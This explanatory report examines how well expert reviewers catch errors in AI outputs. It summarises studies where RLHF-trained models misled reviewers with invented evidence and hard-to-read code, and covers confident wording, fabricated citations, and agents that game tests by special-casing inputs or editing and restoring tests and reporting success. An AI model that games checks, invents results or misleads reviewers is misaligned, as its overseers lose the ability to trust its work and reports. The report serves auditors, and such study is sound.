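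Leape suspected a shared bias in the opposite direction. He argued that by the time of Hayward and Hofer's study, most physicians had heard the large estimates of deaths from medical error and did not want to believe them, so the reviewers may have been unconsciously reluctant to call a death preventable. He offered no direct evidence for this. The reviewers' level of agreement could not show which bias they had, if any, because either one would have raised it.

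A similar bias could have affected *GDPval*. The professionals grading the work were not told who had produced it, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the style may have given it away. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. If most graders disliked work that looked machine-made, they would have agreed with each other more often, and the models' scores would have been too low. An auditor could use control items to check for this bias, for example by rewriting good human work in a recognisably AI-like style, without changing its content, and seeing whether the grades fall.

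## Do reviewers miss more errors when a model was trained for human approval?

Experts can agree and still be wrong, and training a model for human approval may make this more likely. The model can score higher by answering better or by making its wrong answers harder to recognise. An expert auditing the model may then overlook the same errors as the people who rated its answers during training.

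The usual way to train a model for approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and its predictions become the proxy reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers miss more errors in a model's responses after the model is trained this way.

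### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long text, along with two possible answers, and argued for the one it chose. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution to a hard problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

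Wen and colleagues ran three experiments with small language models, each using a different proxy reward. Two of the experiments used a reading task. In one, the reward model had learned from people's judgements of arguments about the texts. In the other, it had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The third experiment used a programming task. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated a human check by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests. They chose two because reviewers in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

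Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, reviewed the reading task, and 10 engineering and computer science students reviewed the programming task. The researchers had hired more people, given them practice items, and dropped those who were careless or agreed with the model too readily. Reviewers had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

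After the model was trained for human approval, reviewers approved more of its outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The approval rate rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two reading experiments and by 14.3 points in programming.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
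| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues report that, after the model was trained for human approval, the rate at which reviewers approved wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. Those figures are percentage points. Relative to the starting rates, reviewers approved about 60% more wrong outputs on both tasks. Their sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs they caught, fell from 59% to 35% on reading and from 70% to 52% on programming. In the first reading experiment, reviewers were wrong more than half the time once the model had been trained.

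The rates of approved errors come from about 100 questions in each experiment that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. Laziness cannot explain it either, because reviewers used the full three minutes on the reading task with both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The error rate rose for more than 70% of the reviewers in each reading experiment and for 90% in programming, although the statistical evidence for programming is weak because there were only ten programmers.

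An auditor who relied on these reviewers would have concluded that the model had improved, even with this blind before-and-after comparison. The researchers could tell otherwise only because they had the correct answers.

The researchers also trained models on the true answers instead of the proxy rewards. Correctness improved, and the rate of approved errors rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the proxy rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

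### How the wrong answers persuaded people

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing afterwards. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with a made-up quotation full of economic figures, and the reviewer cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. It also selected real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which reviewers noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and their flaws were subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

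Before the training, the model's wrong answers to programming tasks usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After the training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier version's passed 58.3%, but the reviewer found the fault only in the earlier one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions (small, named pieces of code that do one job), so reviewers relied more on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

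### The 2026 reanalysis

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code. They had meant to build on the work, but when they repeated the training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

They found that the code cut each text to about 480 tokens before giving it to the model. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the text. It could not tell whether an answer was correct or a quotation real, so it could reward little except how convincing an argument sounded. A model trained this way has almost no chance to learn to answer correctly, and inventing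 evidence is an obvious way for it to score well.

The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

They corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena. Both models now received the full text, which required a newer language model that could handle longer inputs. They also told the language model to reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

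Because several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues then shortened the texts again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the new language model and instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy. They conclude that the original result is fragile, since a different model or different instructions were enough to remove it. They also write that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. This test contradicts that claim, because the hacking did not return when they removed the text again.

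Chandna and colleagues also use a narrow definition. If the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, the model may still be learning to persuade, and only a test with human reviewers could show whether it is. They did not repeat the human part of the study. They also did not rerun the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, partly because each corrected run needed eight specialised processors for about three days.

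One version of the reanalysis includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately used flawed rewards, but never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They say they withheld the text to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They add that popular training software commonly shortens texts, but accept that the leading AI companies may have the resources to use longer ones.

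The point about hurried raters is reasonable, but they can still look up a suspicious quotation if they have the text. Judges in the earlier research that the study drew on had a tool that verified quotations. The original paper also calls its training standard and does not mention the shortened texts or the reward model's missing information, so readers could not have known how unusual the conditions were.

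### What is still in dispute

Both sides accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say this incentive is clear in theory and has already had an effect in products trained on user feedback. They doubt that the study shows much about how strongly it affects ordinary training with paid raters, and they think the study's figures are probably far too high.

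The reviewers' verdicts are still real data, and people who were trying to find errors approved more of them after the model's training. The study cannot establish how often normal training would produce such a model, so an auditor should not use the 24 or 18 points to predict how many errors experts will miss in a commercial chatbot.

Other experiments provide evidence that the incentive exists. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues found that training for immediate satisfaction raised the share of perfect ratings by 48%, to more than 80% of responses. In the shopping task, four kinds of misleading language became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel" words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. All four also increased on political questions, by about 4% to 10%. These results do not show whether a careful reviewer would have noticed the misleading language.

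### Confident wording

A wrong answer may also get past a reviewer simply because it sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer in either an authoritative or an uncertain tone. Crowdworkers, recruited online for small paid tasks, then marked the errors without seeing these instructions. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

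The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in uncertain answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the uncertain answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Like tone, relevance can influence judgements of fact. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers responses that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question. Their general impression of a response seems to have affected their other judgements of it. The researchers think precise instructions, more examples and knowledgeable, trained graders could reduce this problem.

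More assertive answers also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. People may reward confidence, or better answers may tend to sound more confident. If people do reward confidence, a model trained on their ratings would learn to sound confident even when it was wrong.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) later reported the same general problem in several languages. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separates tone from accuracy more cleanly. It randomly assigns a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not the reasoning contains an error, and creates that tone by replacing words such as "might" with words such as "definitely". Changing only the tone words largely avoids a problem in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, where asking for a different tone could also change what the model claimed.

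Automated judges have a similar weakness. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two answers more assertive shifted the judges' verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under the ordinary grading procedure. A second procedure reduced the shift to between 0 and 2 points, and a third increased it to between 8 and 14.

### Polished answers about the news

In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that used its own AI model to grade chatbots' answers to news questions, reported that the answers that looked most professional and had the most impressive citations were also the most likely to hide factual errors. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, the study covered 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on politics, the economy, health and other subjects, and about 30% contained at least one factual error. Many of the errors sounded precise. For example, one Gemini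 answer put the increase in certain Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

Forum AI supports a link between polish and error mainly by comparing products. Claude had the best average score for its sources, but 41% of its answers contained an error, compared with 9% for ChatGPT. This shows that good sources do not guarantee accuracy, but not that Claude's polished answers are more likely to be wrong than its plain ones. Detailed answers also make more claims, so they have more chances to contain an error.

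AI judges graded the answers that Forum AI describes as "expert-judged". The experts, who included former officials, economists and journalists, only set the standard, and the company adjusted the AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. The announcement does not give a kappa or say whether agreement was equally high for polished and plain answers. If confident wording influenced the judges, they probably missed errors in polished answers, and the true link is stronger than reported. But if the judges were better at catching wrong dates and figures than vague falsehoods, they may have exaggerated the link.

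Even if the finding is correct, it is about how often polished answers are wrong, not how often people notice the errors. An audit would be least reliable if polished answers had more errors and experts also caught a smaller share of them.

### Do experts with more time and tools do better?

Experts with enough time would probably avoid many of the mistakes in the reading task. Reading a 5,000-token text takes about 15 minutes, and the reviewers had three. The people who supplied the correct answers had no time limit, but they had not read the model's arguments, so their success does not prove that time protects against persuasion. Tools would also help, since a text search would show that an invented quotation is missing.

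Extra time helps less if the expert spends it on the same kind of check as the reward. In the programming task, the reward came from two simple tests, and the reviewers also relied on a few simple tests. They worked slightly harder on the trained model's programs and still approved more of the faulty ones. A professional who runs a handful of ordinary examples could make the same mistake. Testing large or unusual inputs would be more likely to expose the fault, and so would reading the code for problems that tests do not cover, as METR's maintainers did.

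Expertise may also do less to prevent missed errors when the experts' own preferences were part of the reward. If OpenAI trains a model on its physicians' rubrics, for example, physicians who later audit that model may be in much the same position as the reviewers in the study by Wen and colleagues. However, they would still know far more about the subject than those reviewers, and could look up a doubtful claim.

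It is unclear how much these advantages help, because Wen and colleagues did not compare reviewers of different ability, a limitation they acknowledge. An auditor could test a particular panel by giving it outputs with known errors from before and after training, randomly assigning the tone of each output, and comparing how many errors the experts find.

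## Which faults in code do expert reviewers miss?

Researchers have tested code reviewers by giving them programs with known faults. The number of faults they find depends on their skill and on where the evidence lies. Some faults are visible in the lines a patch changes, others appear when the program runs, and a few leave traces only in the trajectory, the record of the steps the AI took to produce the code.

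| Where the evidence lies | Typical faults | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The changed lines | Hard-coded answers, special cases for the tests, swallowed errors | Careful reading and knowledge of the task |
| The running program | Failures on rare inputs, slow paths, many security holes | A working copy and inputs that the tests do not cover |
| The trajectory | Tests edited and then restored, results claimed but never produced | The agent's commands and their output |

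A swallowed error is a failure that the program catches and ignores, continuing as if the step had worked. A slow path is code that takes far too long on some inputs, such as a search that is instant on 100 records but takes hours on a million. The line between faults found by reading code and faults found by running it is loose, because a skilled reader can often spot a security hole without running anything.

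### A function that passes by special-casing

In this invented example, a shop charges 5 euros per parcel plus 2 euros per kilogram. It asks an AI agent to add 50% to the price of parcels over 10 kg. The agent can see two tests, which expect a price of 11 euros for a 3 kg parcel and 43.50 for a 12 kg parcel. It writes:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg):
    cost = 5 + 2 * weight_kg
    if weight_kg == 12:   # heavy parcel surcharge
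        cost = 43.5
    return cost
```

Both tests pass, but a 20 kg parcel costs 45 euros instead of 67.50, because the surcharge applies only at exactly 12 kg. Gabor and colleagues found real programs of this kind in *EvilGenie*.

A reviewer who compares the condition with the request will see "exactly 12" where the shop asked for "over 10". Trying a 20 kg parcel would also expose the fault. A hurried reviewer might read the comment, rerun the two tests and approve the code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions with or without comments. They found that the comments influenced how closely the programmers' submissions matched the AI's code, regardless of expertise. The experiment didn't measure missed faults, but a reassuring comment could plausibly sway a reviewer too.

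The special case would be harder to recognise if the agent put it in a settings file, as a table of surcharges with a single entry of 14.50 euros for 12 kg. The function would contain one ordinary line that looks up the surcharge. A reviewer who opened the table might still think the entry came from a real agreement with a courier, but somebody who worked at the shop would know there was none.

Even a reviewer who rejects the function may record it as an ordinary bug. The best sign of gaming is that the 12 in the code matches the 12 in the test, which a reviewer can notice only with access to the tests.

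### How many planted bugs do paid reviewers catch?

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested the people whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. They asked for bugs that a code-reviewing language model missed in at least one of three attempts, and the contractors could check their bugs against that model.

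Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and their median review took about 50 minutes. They could run the code and look things up. ChatGPT also wrote reviews, as did CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find faults in code. To score the reviews, contractors read the description of the planted bug and judged whether each review had caught it, without knowing who or what had written the review.

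The human reviewers caught far fewer of the planted bugs than either model. McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews and gave three reasons, in order of importance: the reviewers made too few comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular programming library, and some bugs were hard to spot. The reviewers had plenty of time by the standards of such experiments, so they may have made few comments because they stopped looking after finding a problem or two. The researchers also say that some people could surely have beaten the models of the time, so the result describes typical paid reviewers, not the best available experts.

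In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens a file only if the file is inside the folder "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". This correctly accepts a file in that folder and refuses one in "/home", so a reviewer who tried only those two cases would find no fault. But the function would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-private", because their paths begin with the same characters. CriticGPT pointed this out, but in the same review it also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

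Unfounded or trivial complaints were common. Both models made them, and invented bugs, much more often than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review and edited it covered more of the real problems than people working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time, meaning that another contractor preferred the assisted review in about 60% of comparisons. The figure does not measure how many bugs the reviewers caught. OpenAI acknowledges that reviewers sometimes made mistakes after reading about a problem that CriticGPT had invented.

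Reviews that made more claims were more likely to identify the planted bug, but also more likely to report a bug that didn't exist. An auditor who gives reviewers a critique can therefore expect them to find more real bugs and raise more false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also re-examined ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, they showed its critique to a contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The fourfold difference can't be attributed to the critiques alone, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged.

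### How planted bugs differ from real ones

The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find than the bugs contractors had reported in ordinary ChatGPT answers. But a person had already caught each of those ordinary bugs, so they don't represent the bugs everybody misses either. Planted bugs also tend to sit in one place. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes bugs planted in AI-written code for students as mostly small, local changes. McAleese and colleagues did not study faults spread over many lines, and their programs were short. Their contractors were trying to write subtle bugs, not to game a set of tests, so the results don't include a catch rate for code that special-cases the tests.

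Researchers can collect faults that real reviewers passed instead of planting bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gathered 865 bugs that developers caught while reviewing a change and 736 that came to light only after the merge. To find the second group, the researchers traced each repaired bug back to the change that introduced it and used a language model to remove doubtful cases.

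The later group makes up 46% of the total, but this is not the share of bugs that reviewers miss, because the researchers collected and filtered the two groups differently and nobody knows how many bugs in the merged code remain undiscovered. Reviewers may also have been unable to find some of the bugs at the time. The researchers checked a random 40 of their cases to see whether each was a concrete defect and whether a reviewer could have detected it from the context available.

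### Rare inputs and security holes

In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues took difficult programming problems and paired a solution that passed all the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. They could not run either program, so they had to work out what each did by reading it. They did worse as the problems got harder, and CriticGPT-style critiques did not help significantly. The researchers suspect that the critics were at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the fault.

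No group in that test could run the code, so the test does not show how much running it would have helped. Wen and colleagues' programming task showed that running a program is not enough if the reviewer tries only easy inputs.

Security holes are a hard case of the same problem, because the program works for every normal user and fails only for an attacker. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known holes of three types:

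- SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form and the site executes them.
- Cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets the site to run a malicious script in other visitors' browsers.
- Cross-site request forgery, where a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site the visitor is logged in to.

None of the 30 developers found all seven security holes. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, so an auditor cannot assume that experienced reviewers will find more. Developers who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones, a trade-off that also appeared in the CriticGPT study.

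Some reviewers miss a security flaw because they are not looking for it. In a later experiment, developers reviewed code that failed to check its users' input properly. A significant portion of those who missed the flaw found it once they were warned about it, so they had the knowledge but had not used it. Another 60 still could not find it, probably because they lacked the knowledge.

Developers may also overstate how much attention they give to security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers on what they focus on when reviewing code, and only 9 mentioned security. After the researchers raised it, 111 said they always consider it. An auditor who wants experts to look for security holes, or for special cases written to pass the tests, should therefore ask for this explicitly.

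Whether reviewers catch a security fault also depends on its type. Reviewers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, have mostly missed faults that depend on the details of C++, such as buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. They have also missed cases of cross-site scripting, although most of the security problems they do raise are specific to the web.

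### Does it matter that an AI wrote the code?

AI-written code has a different mix of faults from human code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared programs by human developers with programs by ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder. The AI programs were generally simpler and more repetitive, but they contained more unused code, leftover debugging instructions and high-risk security holes. The human programs were harder to maintain. A reviewer who has learned from human code that simple programs are usually safe could trust these models' code too much. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

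In surveys, reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, report that 61% of 239 practitioners surveyed said they required more evidence before approving it. 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they were still uncertain about it, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

In an experiment with known faults, described by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but the code's complexity did, and developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that their model wrote programs that were harder to read after training.

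Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. Humans had written all of the code before modern AI tools existed, but the researchers planted faults in it and labelled some passages as AI-written, with an invented prompt. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. Their eye movements, which tend to be shorter when people read closely, barely changed in length, so the participants do not seem to have read more thoroughly.

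The researchers did not measure how many faults the participants found. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but people may look longer because they have already noticed something. For an audit, it may be more useful to know that 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Checking the code against the prompt would reveal the fault in the shipping example.

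Reviewers can also see a fault and not report it. Butler and colleagues gave Microsoft engineers four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. Comments were optional at first, and some engineers left none even on code with bugs. The researchers required at least one comment from later participants. The study was about how labels affect ratings, so engineers who left no comment may still have noticed the bugs. In an audit, a reviewer who noticed a fault but did not report it would leave the same record as one who noticed nothing.

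### Faults that only the trajectory shows

Suppose an agent's patch fails one of a project's tests. The agent changes the test's expected result, runs all the tests, and reports that they pass. It then restores the original test. The finished patch contains no trace of the edit, so an expert could read every changed line and find nothing suspicious except, perhaps, the original bug.

Rerunning the tests would expose this false report, but other claims are harder to check. If the agent reports that its change makes a program 30% faster on a month of customer data, the reviewer may not have the data or the computing time to repeat the measurement. With the trajectory, the reviewer can look for the command that measured the speed and compare its output with the report. If the agent never measured the speed, it invented the number.

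Reviewers also need to read test edits in order, to check whether the last run before the agent reported success used the original tests. An agent may legitimately change a test briefly to investigate a bug, then restore it and rerun the full set before reporting success.

METR's maintainers graded finished patches, so they could not have detected this kind of fault unless it also damaged the code. Reviewers in the experiments with planted bugs also saw only code, so their catch rates don't measure how often people would notice a fault in a long trajectory.

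### Expertise, time or missing evidence?

More expertise should help most with faults that take specialised knowledge to find, such as knowledge of an unusual attack, a particular library's behaviour or a customer's pricing rules. General experience did not reliably help the developers who looked for security holes, and a database specialist may be a beginner in browser security, so the auditor has to match the expert to the code.

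Extra time is more useful for finding faults that involve rare inputs, complicated logic or special cases buried in a long patch. But McAleese and colleagues' contractors had 50 minutes and still wrote short reviews, so the auditor also needs to tell reviewers how to use the time. For instance, reviewers could compare each condition in the code with the request and try inputs just above and below every limit. In the shipping example, 11 kg and 13 kg would both give the wrong price.

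A reviewer needs the trajectory to catch tampered tests and invented results, and needs more than the changed lines to catch many faults in the code itself. OpenAI writes that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use, and that its later AI code reviewer needed access to the whole project and the ability to run code. Most earlier attempts had given the model only the changes. A human reviewer who sees only the changes would likewise miss, for example, a new function that duplicates or contradicts one elsewhere in the project.

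Reviewers may not open the evidence even when they have it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One of them said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a problem that an AI reviewer had reported. If the problem was real, the paper's core data were wrong. An auditor can check for this by having reviewers record which files they opened and which inputs they tried. A verdict of "no fault found" is much better evidence from a reviewer who ran the program on twenty unusual inputs than from one who only read the patch.

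## Which fabrications do expert readers miss?

A code reviewer can run a suspicious program, but a doctor or scientist who reads an AI model's report has to decide which of its statements to look up. Suppose a hospital asks an AI research assistant for a short report on a blood-pressure drug, along with a proposal for a new study. The report could contain four kinds of fabrication, and each calls for a different check:

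| Kind of fabrication | Example in the report | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A maximum daily dose twice as high as the real one | Comparing it with the expert's own knowledge or a reference work |
| Invented source | A clinical trial that never took place | Looking up the title |
| Borrowed work presented as new | A study design from a little-known paper, in new words | Searching the literature for the method |
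| Invented action | A claim to have searched a drug-safety database | Reading the log of the assistant's tool calls |

If the grader used in training never looks up references, an invented reference earns as much reward as a real one and takes less work to produce. If the experts don't look them up either, they will find no proxy–expert gap.

### Invented facts in a familiar subject

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports. In a simulated exercise, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic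 ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one of the 20 doctors corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited the draft and still left the error in place. An auditor therefore can't treat edits as proof that somebody checked the content.

Not all of these errors were inventions. The reply about the child gave general advice on stomach viruses, which may have been accurate for a child who had one. Looking up the statements in the reply would not have revealed the error. A doctor had to go back to the original message, recognise the symptoms and notice that the reply did not fit them. Five of the 20 did so.

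The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Experts in an audit also read mostly sound outputs when faults are rare, but they might miss fewer faults because their job is to find them, while these doctors were trying to answer patients.

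Doctors may also be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. But the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so many of the edits may have been cuts rather than corrections.

An expert who sees the AI's conclusion first may be less likely to reach an independent one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

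| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Correct suggestions may have improved the radiologists' accuracy, so the table does not show how well they would have done alone.

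An auditor could ask experts to read the patient's message and write down their own diagnosis before they open the AI's reply. This would probably have exposed the two missed emergencies in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. It would not have exposed the outdated vaccine advice, since a doctor whose knowledge is out of date would give the same advice. Catching that error requires a current reference work.

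### Invented sources

Expert reviewers also miss invented references, which should be easier to catch because anyone can search for a title. In *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) reported that papers accepted for the 2025 conference contained more than 100 references that AI had apparently made up. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found them after the papers had passed peer review. The NeurIPS board said that in 2025 "reviewers were instructed to flag hallucinations", according to *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post on the affair.

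The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that many of the fake references combined or paraphrased titles and author names from real publications. Others contained made-up web addresses or DOIs (the permanent identifiers of published papers), or full names guessed from an author's initials. A reviewer who knows the field may recognise the topic and one of the names and read on without checking the reference.

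GPTZero has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. Its chief executive, Edward Tian, told Fortune (2026) that the company had recently found 50 invented references in papers under review for another AI conference, ICLR, and that ICLR had hired it to check future submissions. But readers can easily check whether a reference is real, so they don't have to rely on the company's software.

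The NeurIPS board suggested a more innocent explanation for some of the errors, which was that an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. The board said that even if 1.1% of the papers contained incorrect references because of language models, this would not necessarily invalidate their content. An auditor should therefore record whether an incorrect reference is a garbled version of a real source, which a reader can still find and use to check the claim, or has no real source behind it, which leaves the claim unsupported.

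*Machine learning research is not serious research* also raises the question of what readers can infer about the rest of a paper from one invented reference. An auditor who finds one in an AI model's output has at least a good reason to check the other references there, since the same model probably wrote them all.

These cases do not show how often reviewers miss false references. The NeurIPS findings cover only accepted papers, so they leave out any that reviewers rejected for a false reference. They do show that telling reviewers to flag fabrications doesn't ensure that they look for them. Reviewers mainly assess a paper's ideas and experiments, and looking up 50 references at a minute each would take most of an hour. Chatbots' references also need checking, since the *BMJ Open* audit of health advice found that many were incomplete.

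### Experts who look up every source

Experts can find this kind of fabrication when their task includes looking things up. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested AI research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. These tools search a database of legal documents, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. The companies had claimed that this method avoids fabrications, and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

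The researchers asked the tools just over 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support its claims. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about 17% of the time, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research about 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated 43% of the time.

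Checking that each cited case existed would not have caught these errors. A tool that draws on a database of real documents can still cite a real case for something the court never said, and a grader notices this only by opening the case and reading the relevant part. Like confident wording, a real case name with a working link can persuade a hurried lawyer that the rest of the answer is right even when it isn't.

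Magesh and Surani did not have a second group of lawyers grade the same answers without looking anything up, so their study can't show how many more errors the graders caught by looking things up. The NeurIPS case is more direct evidence because reviewers had already passed the papers when somebody found the false references by comparing them with real publications.

The legal error rates are for products from 2024. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web browsing, in each of five fields that include law. But a language model with web access graded the answers, and the questions resembled those of ordinary ChatGPT users. Models have probably improved since 2024, but we can't tell by how much from comparing these figures.

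Experts who have time to look up only some of the references should choose them at random. Suppose an answer has 20 references, three of them invented, and an expert checks five. A random choice will include at least one invented reference about 60% of the time. If only one of the 20 is invented, the chance falls to 25%. An expert who picks the five that look most familiar will probably do worse, because familiar references are more likely to be real. An auditor can also have experts record the passage that supports each claim they checked, which is hard to do without opening the source.

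### Borrowed work presented as new

A research proposal can be accurate and well written but copied from somebody else. In a 2024 study led by Chenglei Si, researchers in language technology rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel, on average, than ideas by human experts. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, used Si's code to generate proposals of the same kind. They asked 13 experts to read 50 AI-generated research documents and look for existing work that each one resembled, rather than rate their novelty.

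The experts concluded that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either matched an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi had the original papers' authors verify these matches, which should have removed many false alarms. With only 50 documents, the true rate for such proposals could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The experts may also have missed some copying, because they could identify a source only if they knew it or found it.

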